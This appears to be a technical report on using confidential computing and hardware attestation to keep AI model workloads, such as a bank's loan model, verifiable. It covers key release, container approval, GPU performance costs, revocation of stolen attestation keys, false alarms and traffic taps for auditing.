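The interval between checks also affects how many log entries a failed check puts in doubt. Suppose the loan server passes at 10:00 and fails at 10:05. The auditor cannot tell when in those five minutes the server changed, so every entry since 10:00 is in doubt. At two decisions a second, that is 600 entries. The bank can review them if it has kept both results with the log, along with the time of each check and the machine that made each decision. Because the bank has a reason to discard the failed result, the verifier should also send failures to the external witness.

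## Enforcing placement when the scheduler is not trusted

Many organisations rent their Kubernetes clusters from a cloud provider, which runs the control plane. This includes admission control, the scheduler and the store of labels. *C8s* points out that the customer does not control the control plane's code and cannot run it in a TEE or attest it. If the bank writes a rule that loan models may run only on machines labelled "attested = yes", the provider, or an intruder with the provider's access, could change the rule, the label or the choice of machine. The cluster's records might still show a correct placement, so an auditor cannot treat them as proof.

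An organisation that runs its own control plane can put it in confidential virtual machines and attest it, but then has several more programs to check and update. On a rented cluster, the usual remedy is to leave the scheduler untrusted and encrypt the model's weights. The model's owner releases the key only after the server passes attestation. If the scheduler sends the loan program to an unverified server, the program may start, but it can't read the model.

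### Releasing the key

Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the procedure for a company that supplies a proprietary model to run on a customer's cluster. *C8s* adds detail on how to deliver the key safely. For the loan model, the combined procedure would be:

1. The model's supplier encrypts the weights, gives the key to a key broker, and writes a policy listing the software and hardware that may receive it.
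2. The scheduler picks a machine, and the loan program starts in a confidential virtual machine. The encrypted weights can sit on ordinary storage.
3. The virtual machine asks the broker for the key, and the verifier sends a fresh nonce.
4. The virtual machine generates a temporary key pair. It collects evidence about the CPU, the GPU and its own software, and includes the nonce and the temporary public key.
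5. The verifier checks the evidence against the reference values and the supplier's policy.
6. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the key and then the weights in protected memory, and begins to accept loan applications.

An unverified server might forward a verified machine's evidence as its own, but the reply is encrypted with the temporary public key, so only the verified machine can decrypt it.

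In Nvidia's architecture, an open-source system called Trustee runs the broker, the verifier and the store of reference values. According to Nvidia's *Attestation*, Trustee by default refuses any request that lacks valid evidence from a TEE. Nvidia's *Required Capabilities* forbids keeping model keys in Kubernetes's built-in secret store. The control plane can read that store, so the provider could take the keys without passing any check.

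The broker itself is an attractive target for attackers. *C8s* recommends that the key's owner run a separate service that checks the evidence again and encrypts the key for the workload. The broker then carries only ciphertext, and the owner can refuse any release. Many cloud key services cannot encrypt a key for an arbitrary recipient, so *C8s* also has a fallback in which the broker fetches the unencrypted key and passes it on. With this fallback, an intruder inside the broker could read every key that passes through.

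Who owns the key also matters to the loan auditor. Suppose the supplier holds the only other copy of the model, and its records show that in March it released the key only to virtual machines with approved measurements. The auditor then has good reason to believe that the loan model ran only on such machines. But if the bank trained the model itself, it could keep an unencrypted copy and run it anywhere. Key release would still protect the bank's model from the cloud provider, but the auditor could learn little from it about where the bank ran the model.

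### What key release does not protect

Encrypting a model achieves little if anyone can download the same weights. A bank that uses an openly available model can instead deny unverified servers something else the workload needs, such as the password to the credit database or a certificate for its log-signing key. An unverified server could still run the model, but it could not get the applicants' credit data or sign a valid log entry.

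Key release also doesn't guarantee that the workload will run. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* notes that the cluster operator can delete the workload, block its network connection or refuse to schedule it. The bank can protect against this by keeping a second copy of the loan system, preferably with another provider.

Nobody can take back a key once the workload has it. Suppose the loan program receives its key on Monday, and on Tuesday the supplier learns of a serious firmware flaw and withdraws its approval. The running program still has the key in memory. According to Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, disabling a key makes decryption fail when the service starts. The withdrawal therefore takes full effect only after someone restarts the loan program. If an intruder copied the weights on Monday night, a new key would protect only later versions of the model.

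As Nvidia notes, an approved program can still expose the applicants' data, for example by writing it to a log. A compromised key-release administrator could also add an unsafe program to the policy, and that program would then pass every check.

### One virtual machine for each workload, or one for many

These systems differ in how much they put inside one confidential virtual machine. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, gives each workload its own. Nvidia's reference architecture builds on it and adds GPUs and their attestation. *C8s*, published in April 2026 by the company Confidential.ai, also gives each workload its own virtual machine by default, but can instead turn a whole Kubernetes machine into one confidential virtual machine that many workloads share.

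*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes dstack-capsule, in which workloads share a virtual machine but each can obtain its own evidence. During setup, the virtual machine records its management program, called the agent, in a TDX register that works like a TPM's. It then makes a one-way change that the researchers call a privilege fuse. After that, the register stays fixed and the agent rejects any new workload that requests special access to the machine.

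When a workload needs evidence, the agent hashes the workload's identity and full specification and puts the hash in the free field of the TDX report. The verifier therefore relies on the agent to describe the workload correctly. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a workload claimed another's identity, but the agent ignored the claim and reported the real caller, which it had learned from the operating system's kernel. In another test, starting 20 workloads did not change the register.

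| Design | What the evidence covers | Who approves images | How workloads use GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential Containers, in Nvidia's architecture | One workload's virtual machine, its policy and its GPUs | The model's supplier, by signing them | One virtual machine has exclusive use |
| *C8s*, checked per workload | One workload's virtual machine and its image policy | The customer, by signing them or fixing a list | One virtual machine has exclusive use |
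| *C8s*, checked per machine | The shared virtual machine, plus a hash of each workload | The cluster's owner, through a signed list | Workloads on the machine can share |
| dstack-capsule | The shared virtual machine, plus a hash of each workload's specification | The key service, by authorising workloads | No GPU support yet |

A shared virtual machine saves memory but weakens the separation between workloads. In the per-machine version of *C8s*, an attacker who exploits the shared kernel can read other workloads' memory. If the bank's canteen assistant ran beside the loan model, a break-in through the assistant could expose the model's key. *C8s* therefore recommends giving each customer separate machines where isolation matters, and the bank could run high-risk work on separate machines too.

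Yang and colleagues add barriers inside the shared machine. Each workload has separately encrypted storage, restricted network connections and no administrator rights outside its container. They acknowledge that a successful attack could still reach more workloads than it could with separate virtual machines.

### Approving the container image

A virtual machine's launch measurement doesn't cover a container image that the machine downloads later. In Nvidia's architecture, the virtual machine downloads the image itself, and the hardware measures the software that can check the image's signature. Nvidia's acceptance tests also require the broker to withhold the key if the image is not an approved one. Yang and colleagues argue that, because of the gap in the launch measurement, Confidential Containers proves that a trusted operating system is running, but not which application. This is too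 strong as a criticism of Nvidia's architecture, though it would be right if the bank forgot to switch on the check.

When each workload has its own virtual machine, *C8s* lets the measured configuration contain either a fixed list of image hashes or a customer's public key. The fixed list gives the strongest proof but needs a new measurement whenever it changes. With the key, the virtual machine accepts any image the customer has signed. This suits a bank that updates its software every week, but the auditor then also has to find out which images the bank signed. If workloads share a machine, a program on that machine checks each image against a signed list before starting it, and can refuse to start an image even when the scheduler orders it.

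The verifier in *C8s* lets outsiders read the current list and the previous one. It does not keep a full history, so an auditor who arrives a year later could not get March's list from it. The bank could solve this by sending a digest of every version to the external witness and keeping the full versions with the log.

In dstack-capsule, the hash covers the workload's whole specification, including its commands and settings. But a specification can name an image by a tag such as "loan-model:latest", and someone can later put different software under the same tag without changing the specification's hash. The bank should therefore name images by their own hashes.

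Settings need protection, just as images do. Nvidia warns that settings supplied by the control plane remain untrusted unless they arrive as sealed secrets through Trustee. Suppose the approved loan program reads its maximum loan from such a setting, and the cloud provider changes it from 20,000 to 200. The program would still be genuine and running on a verified machine, but it would refuse almost every applicant. With dstack-capsule, the change would alter the specification's hash, so a verifier that knew the correct hash would detect it.

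### Sharing expensive GPUs

Confidential mode assigns a GPU to one virtual machine at a time, which can leave costly hardware idle. In Nvidia's architecture, every GPU in a server must be in confidential mode, and a workload that needs more than one must be given all of them. A loan model that needed two GPUs would therefore occupy all eight in a typical large server. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* also rules out the company's two methods of dividing a GPU between virtual machines.

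When a whole machine is one confidential virtual machine, *C8s* lets the workloads inside it share a GPU by taking turns or using parts of it. This makes better use of the hardware, but only for workloads that the bank is willing to run on the same kernel. dstack-capsule leaves GPU support to future work, so at present it would suit the bank's logging program or web gateway better than a large language model.

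### The cost in speed

Nvidia advertises inference in confidential mode at up to 98% of normal performance. It tested one model, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs and Intel TDX. The model ran in a Docker container inside a virtual machine, not in Confidential Containers, and the software included recent changes made for confidential mode. Nvidia tried two input lengths, each with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Across the 14 combinations, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of about 4%, and only two combinations reached 98% of normal throughput.

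*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports similar losses of 1% to 3% for well-configured inference on the slightly older B200. The study comes from Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in reporting low losses, but it also reports losses of 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower because the GPUs must encrypt the data they exchange.

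The large slowdowns come mostly from the time the CPU takes to send instructions to the GPU. It sends many for each piece of text, and confidential mode raised the time to send one from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In an artificial test with 181 instructions per step, confidential mode lengthened the step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds, or 140%. When the software recorded all the instructions in advance and sent them as one package on the same hardware, confidential mode lengthened the step from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds, or about 4%. A bank should therefore check its software settings before it buys more GPUs.

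Results for the older H100 vary more. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) found losses of 4% to 8%, which shrank as the GPU processed larger batches of requests and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* reports the same pattern on the H200. A bank that processes applications one at a time would therefore lose more speed than one that groups them.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on Google Cloud. Normal throughput was 17.7% higher than confidential throughput for a model with 7 billion parameters and 21.1% higher for one with 30 billion, so a customer would need that much extra capacity to make up the difference. Relative to normal throughput, the losses were about 15% and 17.5%. The wait for the first word of an answer grew by 21.8% and 27.8%.

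The confidential version of the larger model also reached its limit sooner. With 32 simultaneous requests, the median wait for the first word was 20.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds in normal mode. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity and then testing with real traffic. A bank that tested its loan system only under light traffic might miss this problem until traffic increased.

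Speed tests don't measure how much protection the bank gets in return. Gu and colleagues measured this on an H100 in their paper for MLSys 2026, a machine-learning systems conference. They read the GPU's whole range of control registers from the host, as an attacker might. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned usable values. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, or 1,042 out of about 4.2 million. They also found that large memory transfers took noticeably longer than small ones, which could reveal something about their size. Confidential mode therefore blocks most of this access, but outsiders don't know what the registers that remain readable do.

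### Start-up time and memory

Yang and colleagues compared dstack-capsule with Confidential Containers on servers with 64 GB of memory, using workloads that did almost nothing.

| | dstack-capsule | Confidential Containers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to start a workload | 6.25 seconds | 8.85 seconds |
| Memory the platform needs before any workload starts | 793 MB | Not given |
| Extra memory for each workload | About 2 MB | About 2,075 MB |

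In tests, dstack-capsule ran 86 workloads before reaching the Kubernetes limit on workloads per machine. Confidential Containers would run out of memory at an estimated 30 or so. The difference matters for a bank with dozens of small services, but much less for a large model. An extra 2 GB is about 14% of the memory a 15 GB model needs for its weights, and loading those weights may take far longer than starting the virtual machine.

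*C8s* puts the extra memory for a separate virtual machine at only a few hundred megabytes, so the 2 GB figure probably depends on the configuration. It also reports a longer delay on rented clusters without confidential machines, where the system has to order a new virtual machine from the cloud provider for each workload, which takes tens of seconds. The bank could keep spare ones running, but would have to pay for them while they sit idle.

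These delays occur when a workload starts, not with every loan application. Nvidia's *Sizing and Performance* gives no standard start-up figures and recommends that customers measure each stage, including attestation, key release, and decrypting and loading the model, on their own systems. In the Blackwell benchmark, confidential mode reserved only a fixed 700 MB of GPU memory on a B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory.

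### When the verifier is down

As with Gatekeeper, the bank must decide in advance what happens when the verifier or key broker stops responding. Nvidia's acceptance tests require the workload to "fail closed", meaning it does not run without a successful check. The same applies if the verifier lacks current certificates or reference values. A fault in a chip maker's online service could therefore stop the loan model from starting, even if nothing was wrong with the bank's machines. The bank can keep local copies of the certificates and reference values, but old copies may miss a recent revocation.

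Letting workloads start unchecked would keep the loan system running, but it would give an attacker a way around the check. The cloud provider controls the network between the workload and the verifier, so it could cut the connection and wait for the bank's rule to let the workload through. The bank would also need to keep a spare copy of the model's key outside the broker, and whoever held that copy could use it on any machine.

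A missing answer is still different from a failed check. Unknown firmware gives the bank a reason to distrust the machine, but if the verifier doesn't respond, the bank only lacks new information about a machine that may have passed an hour ago. *C8s* uses this difference by issuing certificates that last for hours to workloads that pass, which need them to communicate with each other. When the verifier is down, running workloads continue until their certificates expire, but new ones cannot join.

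Suppose the certificates last six hours and the verifier is down for two. If workloads renew only at the last moment, and their renewal times are evenly spread, a third of them will lose their certificates during the outage. If they renew after three hours, each will have at least three hours left when the outage starts, and none will be cut off. This doubles the number of checks. Longer-lasting certificates would avoid the extra checks, but they would also let a workload keep communicating for longer after the bank withdrew its approval.

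A second verifier makes outages less likely. *C8s* runs two copies, each able to work alone. If both fail at once, they lose the signing key they kept in protected memory, and the cluster's owner has to attest a new verifier before any workload can get a new certificate. Nvidia leaves customers to arrange spare copies of Trustee.

For loans, the bank can reasonably refuse to start new copies of the model, let running copies continue for a few hours, and have staff decide urgent applications by hand. Stopping a fraud detector might do more harm, because criminals could use the outage to move stolen money. The bank could keep an older detector that needs no secret key, and run it on any machine until the verifier is working again. The older detector's log entries should record that no valid attestation result existed at the time, so that an auditor gives them no more weight than ordinary signed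 entries.

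## What happens when attestation is wrong

A wrong attestation result is harder for the bank to notice than a verifier outage, because it looks the same as a correct one. The verifier may pass a bad machine, which then receives loan applications and signs log entries, or fail a good one, which then sits idle while staff investigate an intrusion that never happened. A bank that tightens its policy to avoid the first error will usually get more of the second.

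### A stolen attestation key

In 2025, researchers used physical access to extract attestation keys from fully updated servers, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. Anyone with such a key can write a report containing the approved measurements, the verifier's nonce and the hash of any log-signing key, and sign it on an ordinary laptop. The report passes verification because the manufacturer's certificates are genuine.

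The bank is at risk even if its own server is secure. A verifier that accepts any genuine processor with the right measurements will also accept a report signed with a key from a stranger's server. The stranger could use such a report to obtain the loan model's decryption key. A bank employee with a stolen signing key could create an "attested" refusal that no approved program made.

Some keys protect many machines. In April, Intel (2026) responded to a researcher's claim to have extracted a key that unlocks the individual keys of a family of low-cost processors. Intel said the problem did not affect TDX or any other processor family. If a shared key leaked, verifiers would have to distrust every machine in the family, because revoking one machine's certificate would achieve little.

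### What the makers promise

Intel treats physical attacks of this kind as outside its protection. Its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access, and no protection against altering data or replaying old data. Intel had published these limits in 2021, and it decided not to issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a security flaw. Intel kept to this position in its October 2025 statement, *TEE.fail*, after further research appeared. On the same day, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for not planning a fix.

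This is consistent, since neither company had promised otherwise. The position suits a customer mainly worried about a hacked host or a curious administrator, but not the loan auditor if the bank keeps the server in its own building.

Both makers have since offered more than their threat models require. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) concerns a different flaw that might let someone with physical access run code on the processor's security component. AMD still placed the attack outside its threat model but released firmware fixes, the earliest in November 2025. A verifier can identify a fixed server processor from a particular bit in the platform information. For one processor family, the update did not change the bootloader's version number, so a verifier that checked only that number could not tell a fixed machine from an unfixed one.

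Intel recommends a stronger memory-protection mode on its newer server processors, which helps against one of the published attacks but not all of them. It also advises relying parties to find out how well a machine's owner physically protects it, and has developed a way for owners to show which machines are theirs.

### Guards, owners and guest lists

The makers leave physical protection to whoever runs the building. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes cloud data centres with armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. An outsider would probably need accomplices to reach a server there, and would struggle to avoid leaving a trace. The author therefore considers it reasonable to rely on the building's security for most purposes. That security offers less protection against a government order that the provider is forbidden to disclose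 to its customers, or against an insider who alters the firmware before it reaches the server.

A verifier also needs to establish whether the machine is in such a building. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a working draft from Intel, defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Each SGX or TDX machine has an identifier that appears in its evidence. The owner, or someone acting for the owner, signs a statement linking that identifier to the owner's name. The verifier matches the identifier in the evidence to the one in the statement and passes the name to the relying party, which decides whether that owner is acceptable.

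Suppose the bank rents its server from a cloud provider and accepts only machines that have a statement signed by the provider. A forger with a key from a workshop machine would fail, because the provider never signed one for that machine. The forger would have to get past the guards and extract a key from one of the provider's own machines.

The statement identifies an owner but not an address, so the bank must still assume that the provider keeps its machines in guarded buildings. Like the location proof from Rezabek and colleagues, the statement adds nothing for the auditor if the bank owns the server.

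Old statements are a weakness too. Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default, and the draft has no way to revoke a single statement. If a provider signed one in 2026 and sold the server in 2028, the statement could remain valid until 2031. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods and a factory reset whenever a machine changes hands, which gives it a new identifier that the old statement doesn't match. But someone who had extracted the key before the reset could presumably still present the old identifier with the old statement until the statement expired or Intel revoked the key.

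Networks that had let anyone contribute a machine were especially vulnerable to forged evidence. According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response to the 2025 research either already controlled who could join or began to do so. The bank can easily apply the same rule because it knows which servers it bought or rented. It can record each server's identity on delivery and have the verifier reject any other machine, even one whose evidence passes every other check. This keeps out keys from other people's machines, but an employee could still extract a key from a listed server or add a machine to the list. The bank should therefore send each version of the list to the external witness, so the auditor can see when a machine was added.

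### Firmware updates and renewed certificates

Many flaws can be fixed in firmware, and the verifier then has to distinguish machines with the fix from those without it. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a regular procedure in which Intel publishes the fix, new reference data and new certificates for the affected machines. Some updates can take effect while virtual machines keep running, if the host software supports it. For others, the operator has to close every SGX enclave or restart the server with new firmware.

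A default setting in Intel's service can let machines without the latest fixes pass attestation for a year. Verifiers that request the "early" reference data received the latest round for TDX on 10 February 2026. By default, verifiers get the "standard" data, which won't include that round until 10 February 2027. Until then, a verifier using the default can rate a TDX server as up to date even if its owner has ignored the February 2026 fixes. Intel strongly encourages customers to understand this. A bank that runs its loan model on TDX should probably request the early data.

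The delay gives owners time to install updates before their machines start to fail. Intel also explains how a verifier can set its own grace period. The simplest method is to keep a local copy of the reference data and refresh it only when the servers are ready, but this gives every workload the same grace period. To give the canteen assistant three months and the loan model one week, the bank would have to customise the checking software.

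The checking software can also have faults. For several update rounds, a bug in Intel's checking library could omit some of the security advisories that applied to a TDX machine, although the overall rating stayed correct. Until Intel fixed the bug in late 2025, a policy that rejected machines by advisory number might have passed one that the bank meant to exclude. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed another flaw in the TDX version, which could return too little detail for customers to judge a machine's security. The bank therefore has to update its verifier as well as its servers.

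After a key is stolen, the bank has to secure the machine physically before it renews the certificate. A new certificate shows that the machine now has the fixed firmware, but firmware cannot remove the physical weakness, so someone who still had access to the server could extract the new key too.

### How a revocation spreads

The manufacturer announces that a key is no longer good, because the manufacturer certified it. Intel publishes a signed list of revoked certificates, which verifiers download. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a service that answers queries about individual certificates with "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and each answer is valid for a limited time. From there the news spreads in stages:

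1. Someone suspects misuse of a key and reports it to the manufacturer.
2. The manufacturer investigates and revokes the certificate.
3. The verifier gets the new list or answer, and the machine fails its next check.
4. The attestation service removes the machine's label, so the scheduler sends it no new loan work. The key broker refuses its requests.
5. The bank evicts the workloads that are still running there and replaces the keys they held.

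The scheduler and the key broker don't normally check revocations with the manufacturer, so a revocation affects them only once it reaches the verifier. In November 2025, Intel revoked a genuine attestation key that the researchers had used to demonstrate fake evidence. It asked verifier operators to make sure their revocation list dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after its public statement on the research. Intel warned that one checking tool came with an old copy of the list and would keep accepting the fake evidence.

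Each stage adds a delay. Suppose the bank's verifier downloads the revocation list once a day and checks every machine every five minutes, and workloads need a certificate, valid for six hours, to communicate with each other. After the manufacturer publishes a revocation, the scheduler could send new work to the machine for up to 24 hours and 5 minutes. A workload that renewed its certificate just before the failed check could keep communicating for another six hours. Downloading the list every hour would cut the scheduling delay to 65 minutes with little extra overhead.

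What the owner should do about a revoked certificate depends on which certificate it is. If Nvidia has revoked a GPU's own certificate, it recommends that the owner stop using the GPU and replace it. If it has revoked the certificate for a driver's reference values, the owner only needs a different driver. Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold, which produces a warning. The bank has to decide in advance how to respond to a warning, and a sensible rule might be to send the GPU no new loan work but let running work finish.

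Running workloads are the hardest to deal with because they already hold their keys. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* recommends treating the release of a key or model as a lease that ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. An uncompromised loan program would stop when its lease ran out, but a thief who had copied the model's key could keep using it, so the bank also has to change database passwords and withdraw the log-signing certificate.

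Microsoft's article covers AI running on customers' own premises, such as factories and hospitals, where the cloud connection may be missing or unreliable. These sites cannot rely on live revocation, so they have to check machines against the data they last received. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers an on-site store of reference values and revocation data, but somebody still has to refresh it.

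A ship that runs an AI system might receive new revocation data only on the first of each month. If a manufacturer revoked a key on 2 May, the ship would accept that key until 1 June. The operator could set a maximum age of seven days for revocation data, but then no machine on the ship could pass a check after the first week of the month. To avoid such outages, the operator has to allow data as old as the delivery interval, which means the ship may accept a revoked key for up to a month. Microsoft suggests postponing risky operations when a site lacks acceptable evidence. For example, the ship could keep its navigation aids running but wait until it reached port to load a new model.

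### What becomes of old logs

A revocation also raises doubts about entries the server signed long before it. Suppose the bank's server signs the loan refusal on 10 March, and one minute later the external witness receives a digest that covers the entry. On 20 April, someone opens the server and extracts its keys. The bank discovers the theft on 5 September, and the manufacturer revokes the certificate on 9 September. The auditor arrives the following March.

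| When the witness received the digest | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|
| Before 20 April | The entry is as credible as it was before the theft, because nobody outside the server had the keys. |
| 20 April to 5 September | The entry existed by that date and has not changed since. The signature no longer shows which program wrote it. |
| After 5 September, with the old keys | The entry has no value as an attested record, even if a verifier still passed the machine. The auditor should ask why the bank went on using the keys. |
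| After 5 September, with new keys on a newly checked machine | The auditor can judge the entry on its own evidence. |
| Never | The entry may date from after the theft, whatever date it carries. |

Someone who steals the signing key can backdate entries, so only a date that does not depend on that key, such as the witness's, can distinguish the genuine March entries from later forgeries. Abak's rule that a revoked key discredits all its records is right for a log without such dates, but otherwise it discards valid evidence.

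The evidence for the log-signing key needs an outside date too. Otherwise the thief could generate a new log-signing key in May, use the stolen attestation key to sign a report for it, and backdate everything to March. The bank should include the processor's report and the verifier's result in the digest it sends to the witness. It should also keep the revocation list the verifier used. If the auditor checks March's evidence with an up-to-date verifier, the verifier will reject it because the certificate is now on the list, but that doesn't mean the verifier was wrong in March.

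At 30 decisions a day, the bank logged about 4,140 entries in the 138 days between the theft and its discovery. Most of them are probably genuine, and the auditor can still confirm individual entries from refusal letters, payment records or the web gateway. If the thief took only the attestation key, entries signed with a log-signing key that the verifier had approved in March would remain good evidence. But someone who could reach the attestation key in an open server could perhaps reach the log-signing key too, so the bank would have to show that the log-signing key was safe.

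In practice, nobody may know when the key was stolen. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod points out that someone could attack a processor months or years before it is installed, for instance if it was second-hand, and use the key later. The auditor then has to work from the last date when the key was certainly safe. If an inspector found the server's seals intact on 1 April, entries that the witness received before then remain credible, but those from the first three weeks of April become doubtful even though they were honest. For a second-hand processor of unknown history, there may be no safe date.

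An outside investigator should set the date, because the bank has a motive to choose a late one that saves more of its log. A discovery may also concern a method of attack rather than a particular theft. The research of 2025 gave every auditor reason to ask who could have opened a bank's server, though it gave no bank reason to think that its own had been attacked. The answer affects how much weight the hardware evidence deserves, but it need not lead the auditor to discard the log.

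### When a good machine fails

Manufacturers cause some false alarms. On some GPUs of the H100's generation, Nvidia repairs faulty memory by permanently switching off the affected channels. This changes the GPU's measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the new values, so repaired GPUs failed attestation until their owners installed a newer driver. Nvidia stressed that these failures were not a security problem.

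In August 2025, Intel corrected its reference data, which had required a full firmware update for some processors to get the best rating when a lighter update should have been enough. Because of the error, properly protected servers could miss that rating. After the correction, infrastructure providers still had to fetch new certificates.

A machine can also fail attestation because its processor is old. Once a processor's service life ends, Intel stops assessing it for new flaws, and from the next update round Intel no longer gives it a positive result, even if nobody has altered it. This policy is reasonable for a loan model, but staff should not mistake the failure for a sign of tampering.

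Because bad machines are rare, even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 machines, of which 10 have altered firmware. The check detects 95% of the bad machines and wrongly fails 0.5% of the good ones.

| | Fails the check | Passes the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad machines | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Good machines | 49.95 | 9,940.05 | 9,990 |
| All machines | 59.45 | 9,940.55 | 10,000 |

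(The fractions are averages over many such data centres.) The probability that a machine that fails is really bad is

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49.95) ≈ 0.16

So only about 16% of alarms are real. That share depends heavily on how common bad machines are. If 100 of the 10,000 were bad, the same check would produce 95 real alarms and 49.5 false ones, so about 66% would be real. An alarm is therefore more likely to be real for a server that went missing for a week in transit than for one that has never left a guarded building.

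Repeating the check clears a false alarm only if its cause has gone away. If every false alarm came from a random fault, such as a network timeout, and every bad machine that failed the first check also failed the second, the second check would leave 9.5 real alarms and about 0.25 false ones, so about 97% would be real. But a GPU with repaired memory fails every time until someone updates its driver. If four-fifths of the false alarms had lasting causes like this, about 40 good machines would fail again, and only 19% of the remaining alarms would be real.

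More frequent checks produce more false alarms from random faults. If the 0.5% were all random and the verifier checked every machine every five minutes, it would raise about 14,400 false alarms a day. The bank could wait for three failures in a row before evicting a workload, but a machine that was actually bad would then keep running it for ten more minutes. Stopping new loan work after the first failure and evicting after the third would be a fair compromise.

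### The price of condemning good hardware

The Trusted Computing Group observes that a verifier's decision can effectively determine whether an owner scraps a machine, and that the cost of scrapping modern AI hardware is unacceptable. If each machine in the example costs $300,000, an owner who scrapped every machine that failed attestation would throw away about $17.8 million of hardware, $15 million of it in good condition. If an engineer could investigate each failure in four hours, investigating all 59 or so would take about 240 hours and cost far less.

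According to the group, scrapping machines that fail the check becomes defensible when only a small fraction of failures come from bugs. The example is far from that point. For 95% of alarms to be real, with the same 10 bad machines and the same detection rate, the check could wrongly fail an average of only 0.5 of the 9,990 good machines. That is a false alarm rate of about 0.005%, a hundredth of the rate assumed. Improving detection to catch all 10 bad machines would raise the share of real alarms only from 16.0% to 16.7%.

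Until checks are that reliable, a failure should lead to an investigation. If a GPU's measurements don't match, Nvidia advises the owner to confirm first that the GPU is in production mode with supported software, and to replace the system only if it still fails. The number of failures can also help identify the cause. If 400 machines fail within an hour of a driver update, the update is a much more likely cause than 400 intrusions. But an intruder could alter one machine during the update to hide its failure among the others, so the bank should check that all 400 pass again once it has corrected the reference values.

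A false alarm casts doubt on the log entries since the last successful check, just as a real failure does, and the bank will want to blame a bug. The auditor should ask for an explanation that someone else can test, such as a repair record for the GPU, the driver version at the time and Nvidia's notice about that version. If the same GPU then passes with only the driver changed, the auditor can reasonably accept the entries. If the bank replaced the GPU and destroyed the old one before anyone examined it, the auditor should keep treating the entries as doubtful.

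## Checks that do not rely on the signer's hardware

An auditor who distrusts a bank may still trust the maker of its chips, such as Intel or Nvidia. Rival states may have no chip maker they both trust, since either government could force a domestic maker to certify a false key. Rival firms have the same problem if one of them makes the chips. If the auditor cannot trust the machine that signed a log, the log's entries are unverified claims, and the auditor needs another way to test them.

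### Recording traffic on the cables

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a method for an AI agreement between hostile states. Suppose state A runs a data centre and state B wants to check it:

1. B installs a tap, a device that copies network traffic, on every cable into and out of a group of A's servers. The tap hashes the traffic a few packets at a time.
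2. Only the hashes leave the building. A glass splitter sends them to both states, and A recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that B's tap is sending nothing else.
3. A keeps the traffic, a list of which hashes belong to which job, and the settings needed to rerun each job.
4. Later, B picks some hashes at random. A has to produce the matching traffic inside an isolated room in its own data centre.
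5. At least three small computer clusters in the room, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party, check the traffic against the hashes and rerun the job.
6. If all three agree, a minimal result leaves the room, and both states see it.

B acts as an external witness, since A can't change the traffic once B has the hashes. The trusted equipment can be just a small computer that sends the inputs to a fast but untrusted GPU and compares the GPU's answer with the output A claimed. The computer doesn't reveal the claimed output to the GPU, so a dishonest GPU can't just repeat it.

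On the bank's loan server, a tap would record the application going in and the refusal coming out, whether or not the loan program wrote a log entry. It would miss a second run that stayed inside the monitored group of servers. Cankaya suggests looking for such hidden work by comparing the servers' capacity with their declared workload.

Both sides still have to trust the guards, the cabling and the splitters, though a splitter is simple enough to examine under a microscope. They also have to limit signals that bypass the taps, such as radio transmissions or signals sent through power lines. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but these are design targets, not measured costs. Taps are ordinary technology, and the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to capture its traffic in Frankfurt. The full system,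 with its isolated room and mutually distrustful clusters, is still a draft.

### Repeating a computation exactly

Rerunning a job is useful only if an honest rerun gives the same answer. GPUs add many numbers in parallel and round as they go, so the order of addition can change the result. With rounding to two significant digits, 100 + 4 gives 100, and adding another 4 still gives 100. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 100 + 8 rounds to 110. A dishonest operator could blame a mismatch on such rounding.

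In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya tested this excuse and found that results repeated exactly when five things were known: the GPU model, the exact weights, how the work was divided among GPUs, the software versions, and how many requests the GPU processed together at each step. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary CPUs that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs. It matched every value tested in parts of a language model with 4 billion parameters, as long as the GPU used a publicly documented maths library. With Nvidia's own library, 37.9% of the values in one step differed when an H100 processed a short input, because the library had switched to a proprietary routine. Some compressed models also gave different results on every run, because the GPU added numbers in an unpredictable order.

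These tests covered inference only. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) was repeated exactly for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on matching hardware and software.

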